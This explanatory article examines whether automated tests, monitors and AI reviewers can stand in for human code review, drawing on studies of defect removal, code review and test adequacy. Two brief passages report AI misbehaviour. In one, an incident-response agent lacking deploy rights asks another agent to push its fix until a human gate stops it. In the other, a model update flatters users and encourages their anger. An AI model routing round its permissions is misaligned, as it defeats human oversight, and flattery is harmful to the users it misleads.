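# Automated testing and monitoring as a substitute for human verification

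## How software and AI systems are checked before and after release

Software testing is the practice of running a program, or part of one, to see whether it behaves as intended. Monitoring checks the behaviour of a program already in use. Developers combine both with human verification, in which a person examines a change or its behaviour and judges whether it is right before anyone relies on it. Testing was largely manual until the early 2000s, according to Bender's *Testing Overview*, a chapter on Google's engineering practice. Developers have since automated much of the checking, but people still do most code review, in which a second programmer reads new code.

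Human code review has become the slow step because AI now writes code faster than people can read it. Quartz (2026) reports on a working paper from MIT and Wharton in which autocomplete tools raised the amount of code developers submitted for review by about 40%, and adding conversational assistants brought the increase to 140%. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at a large software company. Of those who could compare, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted writing arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the load per reviewer had doubled at another company, where automated review soon covered more changes than human review did.

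### Faults and failures

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but a programmer updating the price code writes "more than 50" by mistake. The program now contains a fault, a mistake that can make it behave wrongly. On most days the fault has no effect, because the program still correctly charges for delivery on a $30 order and not on an $80 one. A failure, which is when the program actually behaves wrongly, happens only when an order comes to exactly $50 and the customer is charged for delivery.

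The usual vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004. The paper places an error, meaning a wrong element in the system's internal state, between a fault and a failure. In the shop, the error is the wrong charge in the computer's memory. If the customer abandons the basket before the total appears, there has been an error but no failure. A fault is dormant until it produces an error. Google gives an example from real programs, a badly formed logging instruction that crashes the program only when that line runs. In code for rare emergencies, such a fault could stay dormant for a long time.

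A system can also fail when its code does exactly what the specification requires. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. If the shop's written rule was "over $50" but the shop advertised "$50 or more", the programmer could follow the rule correctly and the shop would still overcharge customers who spent exactly $50. Comparing the program with the rule would not reveal the error.

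### A code change on its way to users

The programmer starts with unit tests. A unit test calls one small piece of the program, often a single function, with a known input and compares the result with an expected value. In Bender's example, a calculator has to subtract 5 from 2, and the test expects −3. That expected value is the test's oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is right. A person needs to look only if the two numbers differ and the test fails. Unit tests usually finish in milliseconds, so a team can run them after every edit, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. Graves explains in *Larger Testing* that the engineer who writes a piece of code at Google almost always writes its unit tests too. The shop's programmer tries baskets of $30 and $80, and both tests pass.

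Automated tests can still make a large difference. Bender recounts that at one point around 2005, more than 80% of new releases of Google's search server contained faults that affected users and forced engineers to withdraw them. The team then required tests with every change, and within a year the number of emergency releases fell by half, even though the team was making more changes than ever. This is one team's before-and-after account, with no comparison group.

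Integration tests check how several pieces of a program work together. For example, if the delivery function starts returning its charge in cents while the checkout page expects dollars, each piece passes its own unit tests, and the mismatch appears only when the two run together. System tests, some of which take hours, check the whole program before release, including its speed and whether faults that engineers fixed earlier have returned.

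To keep tests fast, engineers often replace a database or an outside service with a stand-in, which may not behave like the original. Graves points out that this risk compounds. If each stand-in independently has probability *p* of behaving like the original, all *n* do with probability *pⁿ*, so ten stand-ins at 95% each leave about a 40% chance that at least one does not. Unit tests also leave out the configuration files that control how a program runs in live service, and Graves says configuration changes are the leading cause of Google's major outages.

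Static analysis examines a program's text without running it. The tool searches the changed files for known bad patterns, such as a calculation that can never affect the result. Google's 2020 book on its engineering practice describes a system that analysed more than 50,000 changes a day. Developers took no useful action on just under 5% of its warnings. Most warnings are advice that the author of the change may ignore. Google builds a check into the compiler, where it can stop the code from building, only if the check never flags correct code and concerns correctness, not style. Static analysis would not catch the shop's mistake, because "more than 50" is valid code and only someone who knows what the shop promised can tell that it is wrong here.

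Such a person may be involved at the review stage. The programmer submits the change as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the shared code, and a colleague receives the altered lines with a description of their purpose. Google requires three kinds of approval. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and is easy to understand, an owner of that part of the code confirms that the change belongs there, and someone qualified in the programming language confirms that it follows good practice. One reviewer often gives all three. A colleague who remembers the advertisement may ask what happens at exactly $50. Review is partly meant to find such mistakes, but Google cares more about whether other engineers will be able to understand the change later, so a tool that found every fault would still leave some of the reviewer's work undone. In automated review, an AI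 model reads the proposed change and reports problems or approves it.

No test environment reproduces real users' behaviour exactly, so a change still needs checking after it is merged. In a canary release, the team gives the change to a small share of users, the canary group, and compares the results with those of everyone else, the control group. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of the requests it receives. Releasing it to 5% of traffic limits the failures to 1% of all requests (0.05 × 0.20), instead of 20%. An increase that small can be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors in the overall rate, so engineers have to measure the two groups separately. An automated system can then continue the release if the groups have similar error rates. If the canary group does much worse, the system pauses the release, restores the old version or calls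 a person.

The faults a canary release can reveal depend on what people chose to measure. The shop's server answers a $50 order promptly with a normal page but the wrong total, so error rates and response times don't change. Google's *Testing for Reliability* describes a canary as "structured user acceptance" rather than a test, and says it does not always catch new faults.

Once everyone has the new version, automated checks called monitors compare measurements from the running system, such as error counts and delays, with limits that people have set. If a measurement crosses a limit, the monitor raises an alarm or acts. A failed test can block a release before it harms users, but a monitor usually detects a problem only after it has occurred in live service. The quickest remedy is often a rollback, a return to the previous version. A rollback stops further failures but does not reverse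 the effects of earlier ones, such as incorrect delivery charges.

People may keep the final decision even when software handles most of the response to an alarm. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, describes an agent, which is an AI model that carries out tasks with software tools. The agent reads the logs, traces the cause and sometimes writes a repair, but it does not have permission to deploy the repair. After one model upgrade, it asked a second agent, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the attempt. Clinton concludes that a company should restrict an agent's access and actions, including its access to other agents, rather than rely on the instructions it gives the agent.

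No alarm sounds for the shop's fault. It comes to light when a customer with a $50 basket complains.

### An AI model update on its way to users

Developers of AI models also release changes in steps and check each one. A code change may be only a few lines, which a colleague can read and approve, but a model update is a new set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and no colleague can review those line by line. The checks therefore focus on how the model behaves.

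OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how new ChatGPT models were checked that spring. A candidate model first goes through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of scored tasks in mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Staff who know the company's standards also talk to the model, in what they call "vibe checks", to catch problems that the scores miss. Safety evaluations can block a launch. At the time, they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, but also covered answers on subjects such as suicide and health. For the most capable models, testers inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The candidate then goes to a small number of users in an A/B test, a comparison of two versions on live traffic, much like a canary release. The company collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between paired answers,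 and usage patterns. People weigh the results and decide whether to launch, then monitor the release and can roll it back.

Most of these steps have a counterpart in ordinary software. The weak point is the oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct. Subtracting 5 from 2 has one right answer, but a user who describes a quarrel with a friend and asks who was to blame could receive many acceptable replies and many bad ones. OpenAI says that when it decides what to reward in training, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. These criteria can conflict. In April 2025 a model update did well in offline evaluations and pleased users in the A/B test, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it, then began to withdraw it within days because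 the model flattered people and encouraged their anger and doubts.

OpenAI's written rules already discouraged flattery, but its release process did not measure it. User approval was a poor substitute because people can like a reply that is bad for them. The cause was also hard to locate, since engineers could not point to a single faulty line of code. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to produce the behaviour.

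### Three meanings of substitution

Opinion on human review of code is sharply divided. Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian software project that require a person to review every pull request, but they also cite researchers who announce "the end of code review". Part of the disagreement is about what replaces the human reviewer, because people use "substitution" for at least three different arrangements.

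In one arrangement, no person reads any change, and automated checks alone decide what goes into service. An AI model may even have written the tests, in which case a single misunderstanding of what the shop promised could shape both the code and the expected values, and every test would pass.

In selective human reading, people read only a sample of the changes or only the risky ones. Anthropic works this way, according to Clinton. Claude, its AI model, writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges. The company sorts its code by risk and requires human approval for every change to some codebases, while automated reviewers may approve changes elsewhere. People then read a sample of those automated approvals, weighted towards higher risk. Reading the risky changes focuses attention where a fault would do the most damage, but it depends on somebody having classified the code correctly.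 A random sample gives an estimate of how often the unread changes are wrong. If people read the sample only after release, they can audit the changes but cannot protect the first users.

In the remaining arrangement, human specification, people write down what the program must do and which tests it must pass, but do not read the resulting code. The shop's owner might require a charge at $49.99 and free delivery at $50, then accept any program that complies. That would have caught the fault, provided the owner thought of the boundary. It would not reveal that the new code also stores customers' addresses somewhere it should not, unless a test covered that too. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a strict version at the software company StrongDM, where specifications and usage scenarios guide the agents and a rule forbids human review. OpenAI describes a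 team that wrote no code by hand and whose engineers mainly worked on giving agents the tools and structure they needed. However, a team that stops writing code can still read what the agents produce.

Human specification and no human reading can look identical from the outside, since nobody reads the code in either case. The difference is that under human specification, a person has at least decided the oracle, meaning what counts as right. Evidence for one arrangement therefore does not apply automatically to another. For example, a company that does well while its engineers read every risky change has not shown that they could stop reading code altogether.

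A recorded approval also does not prove that a person checked the change. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 35% of developers said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and more of them said this had happened more often since AI-assisted writing arrived than said it had happened less often. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs" (pull requests). When that happens, nobody reads the change before release, even though the company's rules require it.

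## How many faults tests and human reviewers each remove

A reviewer who approves a change without reading it removes no faults from it. A careful reviewer also misses some, and so does every kind of test. Before a team swaps one check for another, it needs some idea of how many faults each would have caught. The usual measure is defect removal efficiency, the share of all known faults that developers find before release:

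*defect removal efficiency = B ÷ (B + A)*

Here *B* is the number of faults that developers find before release, and *A* is the number that anyone finds afterwards. The defect escape rate is *A ÷ (B + A)*, or one minus the removal efficiency. If developers find 90 faults and customers later report 10, the removal efficiency is 90% and the escape rate is 10%.

### How layers combine

Suppose a program starts with 1,000 faults. Unit tests remove half of them, leaving 500. Reviewers find 40% of those, which leaves 300, and system tests catch 60% of what remains. The program goes out with 120 faults, an escape rate of 12%. In general, if each layer removes a share *r* of the faults that reach it,

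*escape rate = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)*

which here is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. No layer removed more than 60%, yet together they removed 88%.

Each rate holds only for the faults that reach that layer. The reviewers in the example found 40% of the faults that had survived unit testing, but they might not find 40% of the original 1,000. If the team gave up its unit tests, reviewers would also face the 500 faults that the tests used to catch. The reviewers' rate would rise if those faults were obvious in the code, and fall if they were arithmetic slips that people easily miss. The original figures don't show which would happen. The formula therefore describes exactly what happened, but its result becomes a guess once somebody adds, drops or reorders a layer. That guess overestimates how many faults will be removed when two layers tend to miss the same ones.

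### Why measured escape rates mislead

Both measures count only the faults that somebody has found. If the program in which developers found 90 faults and customers found 10 has another 20 that nobody has noticed, its true removal efficiency is 75% (90 ÷ 120). A program with few users therefore looks cleaner than the same program with many, and better monitoring may raise a company's escape rate even though its code is no worse. The online shop's fault went uncounted whenever customers paid for delivery on a $50 order without complaining.

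Measured removal efficiency also depends on how long customer reports are counted after release. In *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, Capers Jones (2011) includes faults that customers report within 90 days. The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group, which collects data on software projects, stops after 30 days, so its removal efficiencies are higher. If four of the ten customer reports arrived in the first 30 days, the shorter period would raise the measured efficiency from 90% to 96%. A fault in code for rare emergencies could go unreported in both periods.

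A plain count gives a spelling mistake the same weight as a fault that destroys customers' data. A team could fix hundreds of trivial faults, raise its removal efficiency and still release as many dangerous ones as before. Researchers also disagree on what to count. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, found three definitions of a defect in the literature on review. Some researchers count only problems that make the program fail, others any incorrect code, and others any departure from good quality, including a badly chosen name. A reviewer's count could be several times higher under the broadest definition than under the narrowest.

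### Capers Jones's industry figures

Jones, a consultant who had worked on fault measurement at IBM in the 1970s, used data from more than 13,000 projects to estimate that American software developers in 2011 removed about 85% of defects before release. The best projects removed more than 99%. These defects include mistakes in code, requirements, designs and user manuals, as well as "bad fixes", which are new faults that programmers introduce while repairing old ones. Jones estimated that developers removed 95% of coding faults, 77% of requirements faults and 70% of bad fixes. Using the overall figure for code alone would therefore put escaped faults at 15%, three times Jones's estimate of 5%.

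Jones also estimated what each kind of check removes by itself:

| Check | Average share removed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Formal code inspection | 85% | 60–96% |
| Static analysis | 85% | 65–95% |
| Informal peer review | 50% | 35–60% |
| System testing | 42% | 27–55% |
| Automated unit testing | 40% | 20–50% |
| Regression testing | 35% | 35–45% |

In a formal inspection, a group prepares and then meets to go through the code line by line. Informal peer review is closer to how most programmers now review a pull request, so its 50% figure is more relevant to a team that wants to replace its reviewers. The percentages in the rows are probably not measured against the same set of defects. Jones says static analysis is highly efficient against "many kinds of coding defects", which would not include a defect like the shop's.

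Jones compared testing alone with testing plus inspection in two hypothetical cases. In the first, a program with 5,000 defects goes through four rounds of testing that remove 38%, 40%, 35% and 42% of the defects that reach them, for a total of about 85%. In the second, formal inspections come before testing and the total rises to 98%. Jones chose the inputs for both cases, and the inspected program also starts with fewer defects, has better tests and gets fewer bad fixes. Most of the improvement follows from the assumption that inspections remove 85% of defects. Adding inspections that effective before the original four rounds would be enough to cut the share of defects that escape from 14% to about 2%. The cases show how effective early inspections would help, but they are not evidence that inspections remove that many defects.

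The testing-only case also contains a mistake. Bad fixes should increase the number of remaining defects, but Jones subtracts them after three of the four rounds and ignores them after the other. Adding them each time leaves about 835 defects at release, rather than the 613 Jones reports.

There are other reasons to treat the figures with care. Jones does not explain how the 13,000 projects were chosen or how consistently their developers recorded defects. Some measurements came from companies that had hired Jones to assess their quality, and these may not be typical. Jones's estimates also changed between publications. *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods* says most forms of testing remove less than 35% of faults, whereas none of the 17 forms in the 2011 table averaged below that. Without the project records, an outsider cannot tell whether testing got worse or Jones revised the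 estimate. The broad pattern, that a single kind of test misses more than half of the faults that reach it, is more believable than any particular percentage.

### Change failure rates

Newer industry figures mostly describe how often releases go wrong. DORA, a research programme at Google, defines the change failure rate as the share of changes that degrade the live service and need a remedy such as a rollback or an urgent repair. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports a survey of nearly 5,000 people. About 36% of respondents put their rate at 8% or lower, 26% put it between 8% and 16%, and 38% put it above 16%, including about 6% who put it above 64%. These figures are respondents' estimates for their own organisations, not counts from release records.

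The change failure rate is the share of changes that fail, while the escape rate is the share of faults that get past checking. If two teams each release 100 changes, and ten of each team's changes fail because of one fault each, both teams have a change failure rate of 10%. But if one team wrote 50 faults and caught 40, its escape rate is 20%, and if the other wrote 20 and caught ten, its escape rate is 50%. The change failure rate also leaves out any fault that nobody rushes to fix, so for weeks it would have left out the fault in the shop's delivery charge.

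According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), DORA added the rework rate as a second measure in 2024, after the change failure rate had "consistently behaved like an outlier" among its statistics. The rework rate is the share of a team's deployments that were unplanned and made only to fix a fault users had run into. In the 2025 survey, 47% of respondents reported a rate above 16%. The rework rate comes closer to counting the faults that reach users, but it doesn't measure how many the team caught beforehand.

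The trend may be getting worse as AI writes more code. Google Cloud (2025) reported that teams that had adopted more AI tended to have less stable releases, and argued that a larger volume of changes exposes weak testing. Faros (2026) found that production incidents per pull request had risen by 243% in data from 22,000 developers. Faros has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software for measuring engineering work, and the rise could come from larger pull requests or better recording of incidents as well as from weaker checking.

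### Experiments that compared reading with testing

Researchers can largely avoid the problem of uncounted faults by experimenting on programs whose faults they already know. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) gave 74 people small programs to check. Forty-two were advanced students at the University of Maryland, and 32 were professionals from NASA and the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation who averaged ten years' experience. The four programs ran from 145 to 365 lines and contained 34 faults. Programmers had made most of the faults while writing the code, and the researchers planted others. One fault, similar to the shop's mistake, made a program index words of three letters or more when it should have indexed only longer ones.

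Each person used three methods, each on a different program:

- In code reading, the person received the specification and the source code but could not run the program. The reader worked out what each small piece did, built these up into a description of the whole, and compared that with the specification.
- In functional testing, the person saw the specification but not the code, chose inputs from it (including values at the boundaries of each rule) and examined the results.
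- In structural testing, the person read the code and wrote tests intended to execute every statement. Only then did the tester receive the specification and check the outputs against it.

Averaged over everyone, the three methods found these shares of the faults:

| Kind of fault | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faults | 54% | 55% | 41% |
| Something left out | 56% | 61% | 39% |
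| Interface | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Control | 43% | 67% | 49% |

Code readers found more interface faults than testers did, perhaps because they had to work out how the pieces of code fitted together. An interface fault is a wrong assumption about something outside a piece of code, such as what another piece will pass to it. Functional testers were best at finding control faults, which send the program down the wrong path, for example through a wrong condition. Structural testing was weak at finding missing code, because a forgotten feature has no statement to execute. Of the structural testers, 44% found no faults of this kind.

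Reading and functional testing tied overall, and the evidence favoring reading comes mainly from the professionals. They found about 16 percentage points more of the faults by reading than the average for the two kinds of testing, even though most of their experience was in functional testing. They also found faults faster by reading, at 3.3 an hour compared with about 1.8 for either kind of testing. The first group of students did equally well with reading and functional testing and worse with structural testing. In the second group, which had only 13 students, the methods did not differ reliably.

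The testers' inputs made about 68% of the faults visible in the program's output, and the testers noticed only about 70% of those, so they caught fewer than half of all the faults. Sometimes they accepted a wrong answer that was on the screen. Automatically comparing the output with correct expected values would have prevented that mistake, which is a clear advantage over checking by eye. But it would not have found the faults, about a third of the total, that the chosen inputs never exposed.

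The professionals found half of the faults but believed they had found three-quarters. Readers' estimates matched their actual results fairly closely (a correlation of 0.79), while functional testers' estimates were unrelated to theirs. A tester who sees a long run of correct outputs has little evidence of what else might be wrong.

These results do not show whether an automated test suite outperforms a reviewer today. The testers wrote tests by hand over a few hours and had no tests from earlier years to rerun. The readers had a written specification and a small, self-contained program, which is more than many reviewers get, but the researchers made their task harder by giving them code without comments.

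Later comparisons by other researchers do not agree well. Runeson, Andersson and colleagues (2006), in *What do we know about defect detection methods*, examined ten experiments and two case studies and called the findings somewhat inconclusive. They recommended inspection for requirements and designs, and testing for code. That advice is more favourable to testing than the NASA professionals' results are, but the researchers also concluded that the methods find different kinds of fault and may work best together. A team that chose between reading and testing by a single overall percentage would miss that difference. In Basili and Selby's data, giving up reading would have reduced detection most for interface faults.

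### What reviewers find at work

Most programmers now read a colleague's change on their own screen, when they have time, and write comments beside the lines instead of holding formal inspections. Bacchelli and Bird studied this lighter practice at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). They watched and interviewed 17 people from 16 product teams, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

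Finding faults was the leading motive for code review, and 44% of each surveyed group ranked it first. Only 14% of review comments concerned faults, while 29% suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines. The next largest group was questions and answers about what the change was meant to do. Of the 78 comments on faults, 65 dealt with logic, often a special case that the author had overlooked, and five dealt with security. One senior developer described reviews in which somebody had commented on formatting and missed a security problem, but a senior tester said that review was sometimes a cheaper way to find faults than testing.

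The 14% is a share of comments, not a detection rate, because Bacchelli and Bird did not know how many faults the reviewers had missed. They also sampled only discussions with at least two comments, so a fault that a reviewer pointed out in one comment and the author fixed without replying would not appear. Still, they advised against relying on this kind of review for quality assurance, because reviewers rarely found deep or subtle problems.

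Mäntylä and Lassenius found a similar pattern by counting defects from nine reviews at a company that makes engineering-design software and 23 reviews by students. About 75% of the 759 defects didn't affect what the program visibly did but made the code harder to understand or change, for instance through a misleading name, duplicated code or a function in the wrong place. About a fifth of the industrial findings, and 13% of the students' findings, concerned wrong behaviour. The programmers had already tried out the code before it was reviewed, so earlier tests had probably removed some of the functional faults. The same reviewers might have reported a different mix of defects in untested code.

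*Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* (Beller and colleagues, 2014) found the same three-to-one ratio among more than 1,400 changes that programmers made during review in two open-source projects. In Siy and Votta's earlier study of 130 inspection sessions, which Mäntylä and Lassenius summarise, 60% of findings concerned maintainability, 18% concerned faults that would make the system fail, and 22% were false alarms. Because the pattern appears among companies, students and volunteers, it is unlikely to be peculiar to one workplace.

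Code that is hard to maintain slows later work, which an escape rate does not measure. Mäntylä and Lassenius describe two experiments in which programmers worked on pairs of systems that did the same thing but differed in how well their code was organised. In one, adding a feature to the worse system took 28% longer and fixing errors took 36% longer. In the other, implementing changed requirements took 36% longer and fixing errors took 28% longer. Finding poorly organised code is more useful the longer people will keep changing the program, and almost useless in a script that its author will discard next week. Both experiments predate AI programming tools, so they do not measure how much untidy code slows an AI model.

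*What are code reviews really good for?*, a blog post about a study of seven open-source projects, reports that tools could have accurately detected 38% of the defects that came up in review. Using tools to find those defects would leave reviewers more time for the other 62%.

### Large changes and fast reading

Reviewers can examine only a limited amount of code before they lose attention. The blog Entropic Thoughts, drawing on the 2010 book *Making Software*, estimates that a reviewer finds roughly one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of reviewing in a day, provided they cover fewer than about 50 lines in each ten minutes. That is about six defects and 300 lines an hour. A 1,200-line change would take four hours at that speed, so a reviewer who finishes it in 30 minutes is going eight times too fast. The estimate is a secondhand rule of thumb, and the rate presumably varies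 with the code.

People in the experiments read much more slowly than that. The professionals in Basili and Selby's study spent 2¾ hours on an average program, or roughly 80 lines an hour across all three methods. The students in Mäntylä and Lassenius's study prepared for their reviews at about 130 lines an hour. People detected about 50% of faults at those speeds, and we shouldn't expect the same rate from a colleague who reviews several pull requests between meetings.

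The share of faults found also seems to fall as programs grow, though the evidence for this is weaker. The professionals found on average 5.2 of the seven faults in a 147-line program for handling lists, or about 75%, and 3.4 of the 12 in the 365-line database program, or 28%. But they found fewer than half of the faults in a text formatter only slightly longer than the list program, so what a program does and how hard its faults are to see also mattered.

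The number of changed lines can understate how much a reviewer has to read. Programmers at Microsoft said that a small change in unfamiliar code may require a reviewer to read a lot of the surrounding program. In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, usually deeper and more detailed. Respondents also rated finding faults as the purpose of review that required the most understanding of a change. A reviewer who is short of time or context can still comment on names and formatting, which may partly explain why such comments are so common.

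### What a substitute has to match

Reviewers find more faults than they keep from users, because later tests would have caught some of them anyway. In the opening example, reviewers removed 200 of 500 faults, and 120 escaped the system tests that followed. If the team had skipped review and the system tests had still caught 60% of the faults that reached them, 200 would have escaped. Review therefore kept 80 faults from users. An automated reviewer could find 200 faults without reducing the number that reach users, if the system tests would have caught them all. A fair trial would run the substitute beside human reviewers on the same changes, with the other layers in place, and count the faults that reach users.

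In these studies, careful readers with a specification found about half of the faults in programs of a few hundred lines, and Jones's average for informal peer review is also 50%. Ordinary review of a large or unfamiliar change probably does worse, although none of the studies measured how much worse. An automated check that reliably removed half of the faults left by tests would therefore compare well with the review that most changes receive. It would not match formal inspections if Jones is right that they remove 85% of faults, but few teams would be giving up formal inspections to adopt it. The check could also raise some false alarms, since human reviewers do too. The false-alarm rate in Siy and Votta's inspections was 22%, and Beller and colleagues found that programmers discarded between 7% and 35% of review comments.

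An automated substitute could remove the same percentage of faults as human reviewers and still be a poor replacement. If it caught many wrong conditions but few wrong assumptions between components, it would duplicate what functional tests already do well and miss many of the faults reviewers were best at finding. The comparison has to separate faults by type and severity, and include maintainability findings wherever people will keep working on the code.

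Microsoft's programmers also wanted more from review than finding faults in a particular change. They used it to learn how unfamiliar parts of a product worked, to hear about better solutions and to make sure that more than one person understood each part. Managers valued that review kept anyone from altering the product in secret. One developer listed the whole team as optional reviewers just so that everyone would hear about a change, which an automatic message could also do. It is harder to automate the role of a colleague who has read the code closely enough to repair it when its author is away.

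## Measuring whether a set of tests is thorough enough

A team can count the faults its tests missed only after users have run into some of them, so it needs another measure to decide before release whether the tests are good enough to replace a reviewer. A test adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a set of tests is thorough enough. Most criteria in use are based on either coverage, which is how much of the program the tests run, or mutation testing, which measures how many deliberately inserted faults the tests detect.

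### Coverage of one short function

Suppose the online shop also delivers free to members. This Python function works out the charge. It still contains the original fault, because the shop promised free delivery on orders of $50 or more:

```python
def delivery_charge(total, member):
    charge = 5
    if total > 50 or member:
        charge = 0
    return charge
```

The programmer has three tests:

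| Test | Order | Member? | Correct charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $80 | no | $0 |
| B | $30 | no | $5 |
| C | $30 | yes | $0 |

Coverage is the share of a program's parts that the tests execute. Coverage criteria differ in which parts they count, and statement coverage counts statements. Test A runs every statement in the function, so it alone achieves 100% statement coverage.

Branch coverage, which some researchers call decision coverage, is the percentage of possible decision outcomes that the tests produce. Test A only makes the `if` condition true, so it scores 50% on its own. Test B makes the condition false, so A and B together score 100%.

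Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision, here `total > 50` and `member`, can change the outcome by itself. A and B differ only in the size of the order, B and C differ only in membership, and the outcome changes in both cases, so the three tests together reach 100%. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while trying every combination would take 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

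All three tests pass, but a customer who spends exactly $50 still pays for delivery. A and B are enough for full branch coverage because one order is above the limit and the other is below it. The score doesn't depend on how close they are to the limit.

Stricter criteria would not help here. *Guidelines for Coverage-Based Comparisons of Non-Adequate Test Suites* (Gligoric, Groce and colleagues, 2014) describes several that count paths, or whole routes through a piece of code. The number of paths can double with every decision, so 20 decisions in a row may create more than a million. But the delivery function has only two paths, and A and B already cover both.

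Coverage also can't reveal missing code, as Basili and Selby's structural testers found. Suppose the shop charges everyone $40 to deliver a sofa, but the programmer forgot this rule. The function has no statement about sofas for a test to miss, so the score stays at 100%. A line also counts as covered if a test executes it without checking whether the result is right.

Aviation regulators accept the standard DO-178C, published in 2011, as a way to show that aircraft software is fit to certify. The test coverage it requires depends on how much harm a failure could do. It requires full statement coverage for software whose failure would be "major", adds branch coverage for "hazardous" failures, and adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for "catastrophic" ones, which could bring down the aircraft.

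DO-178C requires developers to derive tests from the written requirements and then measure what those tests cover, rather than write tests to fill gaps in a coverage report. If a branch remains unexecuted, they must find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the branch should not be there. A forgotten sofa rule would be found before coverage was measured, when the test for that requirement failed. Although DO-178C is the best-known rule that mandates high coverage, it still requires human reviews of the requirements, the design and the source code, and for the most critical software someone other than the author must carry out many of these checks.

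### Mutation testing step by step

Mutation testing measures whether tests fail when code is wrong. A tool makes one small change to a copy of the program, such as replacing `>` with `<` or deleting a statement. The altered copy is called a mutant, and the rules for making such changes are called mutation operators. The tool then runs the tests on the mutant, which is "killed" if at least one test fails and survives if they all pass. The tool repeats this for each mutant and counts how many are killed.

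Here are five mutants of the delivery function:

| Change | Tests that fail |
|---|---|
| `or` becomes `and` | A and C |
| `total > 50` becomes `total < 50` | A and B |
| `charge = 5` becomes `charge = 0` | B |
| `charge = 0` deleted | A and C |
| `total > 50` becomes `total >= 50` | none |

The tests reach full MC/DC but kill only four of the five mutants. To kill the survivor, the programmer has to test a non-member's order of exactly $50, the only case in which the mutant and the original behave differently. The programmer must then look up the correct charge and will discover that the mutant is right and the original is wrong.

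Even then, a careless programmer could miss the fault by copying the program's current answer into the test. That test would record $5 as correct, kill the mutant and raise the score to 100%, and it would then fail if anyone fixed the fault.

The formula for the score is

*mutation score = K ÷ (M − E)*

where *M* is the number of mutants, *K* is the number that the tests kill, and *E* is the number of equivalent mutants. An equivalent mutant differs from the original in its text but always behaves in the same way, so no test can kill it. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, give the example of a loop that counts up from zero and stops when the counter equals 10. Changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10" makes no difference, because the counter always reaches 10 first.

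If a tool makes 100 mutants, 10 are equivalent and the tests kill 72, the score is 72 ÷ 90, or 80%. The number of equivalent mutants, *E*, is hard to find because no program can decide in every case whether two programs behave identically, and checking by hand is slow. Researchers often assume that any mutant the developers' full test suite fails to kill is equivalent. This is convenient, but it hides real gaps in the suite. Inozemtseva and Holmes had to treat 35% of one program's mutants as equivalent in this way.

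The same tests can also get vastly different scores with different operators, as Alblwi, Ayad and Mili (2024) showed in *Mutation Coverage is not Strongly Correlated with Mutation Coverage*. A team can compare two scores only if the same tool produced both with the same settings. An 80% score also does not mean that the tests catch 80% of real faults.

Mutants are tiny changes to a program, but many real faults are larger. Two assumptions are meant to justify using mutants to evaluate tests despite this difference. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers usually write nearly correct code, so a typical fault is small. The coupling hypothesis is that tests sensitive enough to detect small faults will also detect most large ones.

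The competent programmer hypothesis looks doubtful if "nearly right" means one wrong symbol. *Can Testedness be Effectively Measured?* (Ahmed, Gopinath and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of 296 errors in the typesetting program TeX, only 21% of which were simple faults. Mutation testing therefore depends heavily on coupling, which researchers can test.

### Coverage when the number of tests stays the same

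Larger sets of tests tend to cover more code and catch more faults, so coverage and fault detection would rise together even if coverage itself were worthless. Inozemtseva and Holmes tried to separate the effect of coverage from that of size. They took five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines, each with at least 600 tests written by its own developers. From each program's tests they drew 1,000 random subsets of three tests, 1,000 of ten, 1,000 of 30, and so on up to 3,000 tests where the program had enough, for a total of 31,000 subsets. They measured each subset's coverage and counted the mutants it killed.

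They scored each subset of tests in two ways. The raw score is the share of all the program's non-equivalent mutants that the subset kills. The normalised score counts only the mutants in code that the subset runs, so it measures how well the tests check the code they reach.

When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the size of the test subsets, coverage correlated strongly with the raw score, at 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 means that the two rankings agree completely. When they compared only subsets of equal size, every correlation fell, generally to a moderate level for the raw score and a low level for the normalised one. The drop varied a lot between programs. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, the raw-score correlation fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

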